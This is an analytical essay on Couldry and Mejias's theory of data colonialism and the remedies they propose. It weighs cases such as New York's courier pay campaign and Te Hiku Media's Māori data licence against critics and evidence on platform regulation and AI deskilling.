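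The campaign has kept winning since then. In September 2025 the council overrode the mayor's veto and extended the minimum to grocery couriers, as ADP (2026) reports. The expanded laws took effect in January 2026 and also require apps to offer customers the option to tip before or at checkout. That month the city sued the delivery company Motoclick and warned more than 60 others. Uber Eats and two smaller apps, Fantuan and HungryPanda, agreed to settle for $5 million and reinstate up to 10,000 couriers they had wrongly removed, according to Bryson (2026), in *NYC Delivery Worker Pay Raise Takes Effect as Apps Face $5M Settlement*.

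None of this reduced the data the apps collect. The pay rule even depends on that data, because nobody can check a courier's pay without a record of when they logged in and how long each delivery took. The apps still track couriers' movements and use the results to assign work, but the city can now demand some of the records and use them on the couriers' behalf. Viljoen would probably count this as progress, since it puts existing data to a fairer purpose, but it is a weak example of resisting data extraction.

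The couriers' case is also a strange fit for a play called "working against the system", because they protested against the apps but won through the council, a city agency and the courts. Mejias and Couldry told D'Alton that the case shows people can "confront platforms and push for reform", while admitting that not all the demands had been met. The two plays seem to depend on each other. The council would have had little reason to act without the protests, and if it hadn't acted, the couriers would still be relying on the apps' goodwill.

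### Working beyond the system

Couldry told Cristaldi that in the remaining play, people help one another remove their lives, as far as possible, from Big Tech's power. This can mean using non-profit networks such as Mastodon, an alternative to X. The more ambitious version is community control of data, and the book's example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand.

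Māori have reasons to distrust both companies and the state with their data, so handing it from a company to a government would not solve much for them. An article in The Spinoff describes how New Zealand's native schools, child welfare system and early statistics office served a policy of assimilation. It adds that heavy surveillance makes Māori more likely to appear in government records such as forensic DNA databanks.

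Te Hiku belongs to five Māori tribes, and for decades it has recorded elders speaking Māori. In 2018 it set out to build software to transcribe those recordings, and asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud. About 2,500 people gave it more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Companies also wanted the data. Lionbridge, an American firm, offered to pay for recordings by the hour, but Te Hiku refused. It has since used its data to build a transcription tool and an app that teaches pronunciation.

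Te Hiku wrote its own licence for the data, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. It acts as the guardian of the recordings and doesn't claim to own them. Anyone who wants access has to ask, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass any benefits back to Māori people. The rules resemble the Aboriginal protocols for film-makers that Couldry and his colleagues praised in 2018, but Te Hiku also builds the technology.

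The Te Hiku example answers some of the objections to earlier proposals. Te Hiku is a kind of data union that refused to sell its data because its members wanted their language to survive more than they wanted an income from it. The example only partly settles who decides, because the guardians answer to five northern tribes, while people across the country speak the language and gave recordings.

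A bigger problem is that Te Hiku can only refuse access to what it holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the internet, including more than a thousand hours that OpenAI classed as Māori. OpenAI didn't need Te Hiku's permission. A community can look after its own archive well and still have no say over what a company learns from other people's recordings. To stop that, the community would need a law, which would mean working within the system again.

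In *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider demands more. He wants communities to be able to govern their "stacks", the technologies they rely on, from servers to apps. He thinks most campaigns against Big Tech neglect this. They organise on the platforms they oppose, which offer few tools for making group decisions or holding anyone in charge to account. He recalls a labour organiser in despair because the workers she was organising were moving to Instagram. On Facebook she could at least put them in a group, but on Instagram only funny, beautiful or infuriating posts would reach them, not notices about next week's union meeting.

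Schneider takes his model from Gandhi, who spun his own cloth to resist the British textile monopoly. Gandhi regarded this everyday self-rule as the heart of the independence movement, and thought civil disobedience would be useless without it. Schneider doesn't think the tool is enough by itself. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has posed at a spinning wheel while closing the boards that gave artisans a voice in policy.

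Mastodon removes the profit motive, but on most of its servers an administrator makes the rules, and a user who dislikes them can only leave. A few servers, such as the cooperative Social.coop, let members vote. Te Hiku comes closer to Schneider's ideal because it controls its archive, its licence and its models, but it trained those models on Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's software. Complete self-government would require making the chips too, which no village or tribe can do, so a community has to choose which layers matter most. Te Hiku's choice to prioritise the data and the rules for using it seems sensible.

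### What reviewers made of the remedies

Most reviewers liked the playbook. In *Mejias and Couldry's Data Grab*, a review in *Surveillance & Society*, Mavrlja (2024) called it "unique in its format" and valued its practical ideas for people to use at work, at university or in their neighbourhoods. Garcia-Arranz, who works at LSE, praised it even more highly. Neither reviewer asked how often the tactics had succeeded.

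Chinmayi Arun (2025), who directs Yale Law School's Information Society Project, examined the remedies more closely in *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*. Arun admired the book but found Mejias and Couldry too optimistic about law. They mostly treat law as something that could protect people, but Arun argues that it also makes data extraction possible, as it once did colonial land seizure and slavery. Contract law and trade secrets let companies keep exclusive control of the data they gather. In California, Proposition 22 benefits companies such as Uber and Lyft by classing their workers as independent contractors, which denies those workers employees' protections.

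Arun has found a real gap in Mejias and Couldry's plan, although "optimistic" is an odd word for two people who keep saying that regulation will never be enough. They mainly worry that new laws are too weak, whereas Arun's argument implies that campaigners should also attack the old laws that companies rely on. New York's couriers won a pay floor without attacking those laws, and they are still independent contractors.

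Arun also doubts that data is much like land or oil, because nobody finds it in a raw state. Somebody has to decide what to record and which categories to put people in, and those choices can do harm before anyone sells or analyses the data. Arun compares the harm to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. If this is right, giving people control over existing data sets is not enough, and they also need a say in how the data is made. This is a good argument for Te Hiku, which Arun praises for letting Māori people record and define their language on their own terms.

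Arun also argues that local movements will struggle unless they join forces across borders. A city can ban face recognition, but the company that makes it can sell it elsewhere, and technology companies lobby bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) for global rules that suit them. The review of *Data Grab* in the journal *Insight Turkey* also notes that the book says little about the UN, the World Bank or the WTO. This is a change for Couldry, whose 2018 team had relied on international bodies to discipline the technology companies.

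Couldry partly agrees. In 2025 he told Alves and Morato that it was "difficult to see clearly" how to resist in practice, but that resistance would take large-scale solidarity across national borders. He looked to civil society to lead, along with some national leaders, and said President Lula's refusal to accept American dominance over technology regulation was inspiring. A year earlier he had warned Cristaldi against giving governments all the power over platforms, because people often trust governments even less than they trust the companies. He wanted society itself to influence how platforms are designed and run, and thought it would take a generation to work out how to do this.

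## Extending the proposals to social media and AI (late 2024 to December 2026)

Couldry wrote *The Space of the World* (2024) alone, as the first book in a trilogy called *Humanising the Future*. The book is about solidarity, which he believes social media are eroding and people will badly need as the climate changes. It focuses on the online social spaces that companies have built, whereas *Data Grab* was mainly about what those companies take from people.

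Couldry argues that a few platforms now contain nearly every place where people can socialize online. He calls this larger environment, which nobody planned, "the space of the world". According to a review by Flew (2026), a media scholar at the University of Sydney, Couldry traces it to the Clinton administration's decision to privatize digital infrastructure, and to later policymakers who declined to regulate the platforms even when the harm became apparent.

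Couldry argues that societies made three mistakes, and he proposes a remedy for each. They let profit-seeking companies design the space, let those companies track everyone in it to sell advertising, and let it grow without limit.

### Rebuilding social media

Couldry treats the handover to companies as the root cause. In *The battle to rebuild our social media has started*, Couldry (2025) connects it to harms as different as young people's poor mental health and the online rabbit holes of isolated adults who went on to commit atrocities. He wants existing communities to host platforms instead. In *Resonance, Not Scalability*, an essay drawn from the book, Couldry (2024) explains that governments would help pay for the infrastructure but not run it, because the risk of censorship is too great.

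This is a better answer to censorship than the MacBride commission gave. But a government can also silence a platform by cutting off its funding. In July 2025 the US Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already granted to public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed the money shut down. An endowment or a licence fee, which Couldry's team suggested for non-profit media in 2018, would be harder to cancel in a single vote.

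Australia barred under-16s from the main social media platforms in December 2025. In *Social media age bans will fail because they are not radical enough*, Couldry (2026) calls such laws a half-measure and says governments should outlaw advertising business models that exploit and steer people's attention. Australians still join the same platforms, with the same design, when they turn 16. Age checks can also involve collecting more data, such as a scan of the user's face.

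Lawmakers would have to define what they were banning. If they banned only tracking-based advertising, platforms could still sell space beside whatever a user was watching, as television does, and would still earn more the longer people watched. Lawmakers would therefore also need to address the platforms' design. The European Commission took a step towards this in February 2026, when it provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications were addictive enough to break the Digital Services Act.

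Couldry argues that social media platforms are too large. A person giving a party could in theory invite seven billion people, he says, but sensibly invites twenty or a hundred. He thinks politics has similar limits, and that neither Aristotle's tradition nor Hobbes's imagined politics on a planetary scale, with everyone reacting to everyone else. He proposes building each platform at the smallest scale needed and leaving gaps between platforms, like firebreaks in a forest, so that abuse spreads less easily. He sees the beginnings of this in Mastodon, whose separately run servers exchange posts but can cut one another off.

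He calls the principle behind this "resonance". When the right sound reaches an object, it resonates at its own natural frequency rather than one imposed on it, and he wants platforms to suit communities in the same way. Platforms would no longer be designed to maximise the time people spend on them.

The firebreaks had an early test in 2019, when Gab, a network popular with the far right, rebuilt itself on Mastodon's software. Many Mastodon servers blocked it, which protected their own users but did not affect what Gab's users posted to one another.

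Smaller spaces are also in tension with the book's purpose. Couldry wants solidarity across the whole world between people whose interests differ, but someone who spends her time in a small community of like-minded people may never meet anyone different. He advises encouraging more connections between online spaces, and between online and offline life, but this only partly solves the problem because more connections also mean fewer barriers to stop harm from spreading.

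The evidence that platform design causes polarisation is weaker than Couldry would like. In late 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave a large group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms but became no less polarised. According to Flew, Couldry replies that studies of individuals and their feeds can't capture a change in society as a whole, and that it is "implausible" for the largest media trend of the decade to have no connection with other social trends. He may be right, since a person given a chronological feed still lives among millions without one. But the same reasoning makes his claim very hard to test, and a country considering a ban on the platforms' main source of income would want more evidence.

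### The social contract with AI

Couldry thinks societies are now repeating the mistake with AI, with more at stake because these products affect how people think as well as where they meet. He made this argument in a keynote in Bremen on 24 October 2025, which Bruns (2025) summarised live in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*. He asked what "social contract" people are entering into with AI, meaning the terms on which a society accepts it into work, education and thought. He argued that companies currently set most of those terms with hardly any public debate.

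AI developers take in far more than the traces people leave on platforms. A company can train a model on a song that a musician chose to post, without putting her under surveillance. People who use the model then supply more training data through their questions and corrections. Personalised assistants would go further by taking in data about a user's whole life. Couldry also objects to companies adding AI features to everyday software without giving people an effective way to refuse them.

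Copyright gives musicians and writers a protection that most data subjects lack. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over about half a million pirated books. But the judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, so the settlement penalized the piracy without restricting the training. Couldry and Mejias had feared a similar outcome from schemes to pay people for data.

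The full argument is in the second book of the trilogy, Couldry's *Predatory AI* (2026). One bookseller lists it for 26 November 2026, and a German listing gives 17 December. The publisher's description promises "a different social contract with AI" that puts social, community and planetary values first, and an account of the damage already under way at work, in education and in the creative industries. The description contains no specific measures, so the talks and interviews are a better guide to those.

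At Bremen, Couldry called on teachers to resist, and thought their struggle mirrors that of everyone else who works with knowledge. He asked researchers to establish which uses of AI are useful. He wanted citizens to defend the university as a place of dialogue where people, not products, manage knowledge, and he wanted society as a whole to hold the debate it had so far skipped.

The task for researchers is the most practical, but Couldry also wants them to be partisan. In a lecture at the University of Colorado, he asked whether critical researchers should choose sides between business and communities in the struggle over everyday infrastructure. He thinks they should, because nobody can sensibly be neutral about a problem as large as the climate emergency either. He adds that scholars should declare their values and still be rigorous about evidence, which will be difficult when they have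 to report that a product from the side they oppose works well.

Couldry wants governments to slow the adoption of AI until they know what it does to people, particularly to children who can scan a homework question and get an instant start on the answer. He compares the present approach to supplying everyone with water before checking that it is safe. He gives Sweden as an example, but overstates the case when he says it has essentially made ChatGPT a basic right. A government-appointed commission recommended in 2024 that everyone in Sweden should have access to AI tools.

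Couldry admires Chinese policymakers for having always, he says, discussed technology in terms of its social consequences. He notes that China was early to limit children's time on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A government with that much control over platforms can also use them to monitor adults. Couldry would not choose Chinese policy for Western societies, and he says China should be aware of data colonialism in its own dealings with Africa, Asia and Latin America. The movement he and Mejias outlined in 2021 rejected Beijing's model as firmly as Silicon Valley's.

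More broadly, Couldry wants countries, and even local communities, to negotiate their own terms. They would decide who controls their digital infrastructure, which platforms they use, what the contracts contain, and how anyone may collect and use their data. He says nobody should collect certain data at all, such as data on how people behave with family and friends.

Local bargaining can work. In Cerrillos, the district of Santiago where residents campaigned against a Google data centre, an environmental court partly withdrew the project's permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with a cooling system that needed much less water. The residents had leverage because Google wanted to build on a particular piece of land, but they had none over the centre's data, which could have come from anywhere.

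Couldry also looks to people who build alternatives. In June 2026 he was billed to speak at Edinburgh with Paola Ricaurte, whose Feminist AI Network has spent six years supporting the development of anti-colonial and feminist AI in Latin America. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI Futures Seminar Series* (2026), her subject would include the obstacles to such work and the need, at times, to "adjust expectations". Couldry was to discuss what resistance looks like and what blocks it.

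### Does AI make people less skilled?

Couldry's most testable warning is that people who rely on AI will lose abilities or never acquire them. At Bremen he wondered whether this could lead to "deconscientisation", a general loss of the capacity for critical reflection. The word adapts a term associated with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who believed education should make people conscious of the forces that shape their lives.

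An experiment in Turkey supports the warning, but also shows how much the chatbot's design can matter. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some secondary-school students an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 for maths practice. Their practice grades were 48 per cent higher than those of students without it. In an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than classmates who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of full answers. They did even better in practice, and their exam results did not suffer.

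There is also some evidence about trained professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not account for the whole drop.

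The danger is real, but it depends heavily on how people use the tool. This supports Couldry's request that researchers sort good uses from bad ones, and gives schools a reason to adopt it slowly. It gives less support to his focus on corporate ownership, because a company could sell a version that gives hints. His best reply is that a company paid by usage has an incentive to sell the version that gives answers, which students will probably prefer. Nobody has shown that a whole society is losing its ability to reflect, and a classroom experiment or a few months of hospital records could not show it.

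In Bruns's account, the keynote described artificial general intelligence as "faraway and possibly unattainable", and as a distraction from everyday uses. Models have improved much since then, and the strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes the deskilling argument more urgent but also changes it. People needed their own skills to correct unreliable AI, but if AI does a task better than they can, Couldry has to argue that the skill is still worth keeping because people can't govern their own affairs without understanding them.

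### Can states restrain Big Tech?

Couldry told the Bremen audience that the European Union, India and Brazil were trying to regulate AI, but that American tariffs limited what they could do. He concluded that state enforcement would not be enough and that consumers and citizens would also have to mobilise. In *The Space of the World* he had already warned that governments acting alone let Big Tech "pick them off".

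Canada fits this description closely. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and within days the Canadian government dropped the tax. Brazil held out for longer. Its Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's platform X in August 2024 for defying court orders, and X complied after about five weeks. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing, among other reasons, the court's treatment of American social media companies.

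The European Union is the hardest case to reconcile with Couldry's argument, because it kept enforcing its laws under the same pressure. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with that law, from entering the country.

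Meta's fine was small, about half a day of its revenue. But the case concerned Meta's practice of making Europeans either accept tracking or pay a subscription, and the company agreed to offer them a free option with less personalised advertising from January 2026. This modestly changed Meta's business model, although Couldry had said that even the best regulators avoid changing business models.

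Meanwhile the EU was loosening its own rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. It would also amend the GDPR to make clear that companies may train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part. They agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 and to add a ban on AI made to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

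American pressure only partly explains this. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Many European politicians also believed that heavy regulation was holding back their economies. Couldry is right that states need public pressure behind them, but the reason is partly domestic. European regulators resisted Washington fairly well on fines but were less able to resist European businesses that wanted the same freedom to use data as their American rivals. The campaigners who opposed the Omnibus had nothing comparable to the courier protests or India's mass petition with which to counter those businesses.

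### Colonialism or ordinary capitalism?

If European companies want looser rules as much as American ones do, "colonialism" may be the wrong word for the problem. The historian Quinn Slobodian makes a version of this argument in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He thinks talk of empire has caught on because it expresses shock at how powerful the technology companies have become. He accepts that it can mobilise people but doubts that it explains much.

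Slobodian objects on historical grounds. People under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people need to be told that a company is harvesting their data. Empires also ruled through local intermediaries, known as compradors, who profited from the arrangement. Users of technology get pleasure from it as well as money, and more than half of Americans own a stake in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and other funds. Slobodian suggests that such people are less like conquered natives than like "creoles", both exploited by the system and invested in it.

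Couldry and Mejias (2026) replied with *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, published in the magazine Public Seminar on 1 December. They note that Pope Leo XIV used the word "colonialism" about the AI industry in an encyclical that year. They agree with Slobodian that capitalism still orders the world economy, and say they aim to trace the colonial history that led to its present stage. They define colonialism as a drive to seize vast assets across the world for the benefit of elites, together with a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. By that definition, it looks colonial to train models on nearly everything writers and artists have made, using data centres that consume land and water.

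They also describe Slobodian as treating colonialism as "no more than a loose metaphor", which is a little unfair, since he takes the history seriously enough to propose better terms from it. Their own definition is too broad, because it would also cover a mining company with good public relations and much of what Slobodian calls capitalism.

The disagreement makes little difference for most practical purposes. Slobodian wants poorer countries to have the means to exercise their sovereignty, and he imagines a digital non-aligned movement and a "Silicon Bandung", named after the 1955 conference of Asian and African states in Indonesia. Couldry and Mejias had outlined their own Non-Aligned Technologies Movement in 2021. Slobodian also favours organised technology workers and points to cooperative platforms, and both ideas would fit easily into the three plays of *Data Grab*.

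They differ more over money. Slobodian thinks that once people see they help create the value of these technologies, they can claim a share of the profits. Suppose a government took a 5 per cent stake in an AI company and paid every citizen £100 a year from it. For Slobodian, this could be a small start, but on the colonial view the payment would give citizens a reason to want more extraction. Here the colonial frame does affect the remedy, because paying a dividend to the colonised would not have made colonial rule acceptable. Yet Couldry and Mejias could reject the £100 without mentioning colonialism, by using their 2019 argument about the space of the self.

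Couldry and Mejias's data colonialism frame has an advantage when the motive for collecting data is power instead of profit. In *Data Colonialism Comes Home To The US* (2025), they applied it to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration unit associated with Elon Musk, which sought access to large federal databases. They argued that "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for making money by tracking people, could not explain this effort. They were right, but opponents sought a remedy in existing US law, suing under the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how federal agencies share people's records.

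Couldry also prefers the term "data colonialism" because he finds it more hopeful. People often say they can't imagine an end to capitalism, he argues, but they know that Indians, Indonesians and South Africans resisted colonial rule. This is reasonable encouragement, and a movement needs some. But independence was easy to imagine because it meant something definite, such as the governor leaving and a new flag going up. It is less clear what an end to data colonialism would look like, since Google has no governor to remove and most people would want to keep using its maps.

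The history is also less hopeful than he suggests. Couldry says that colonialism continued in other ways after the 1960s, and the new states' attempt to take control of their communications ended when the MacBride proposals failed. People have never ended capitalism, but they have often won particular reforms, such as the eight-hour day and a minimum wage for couriers. It is at least as easy to imagine repeating those victories.
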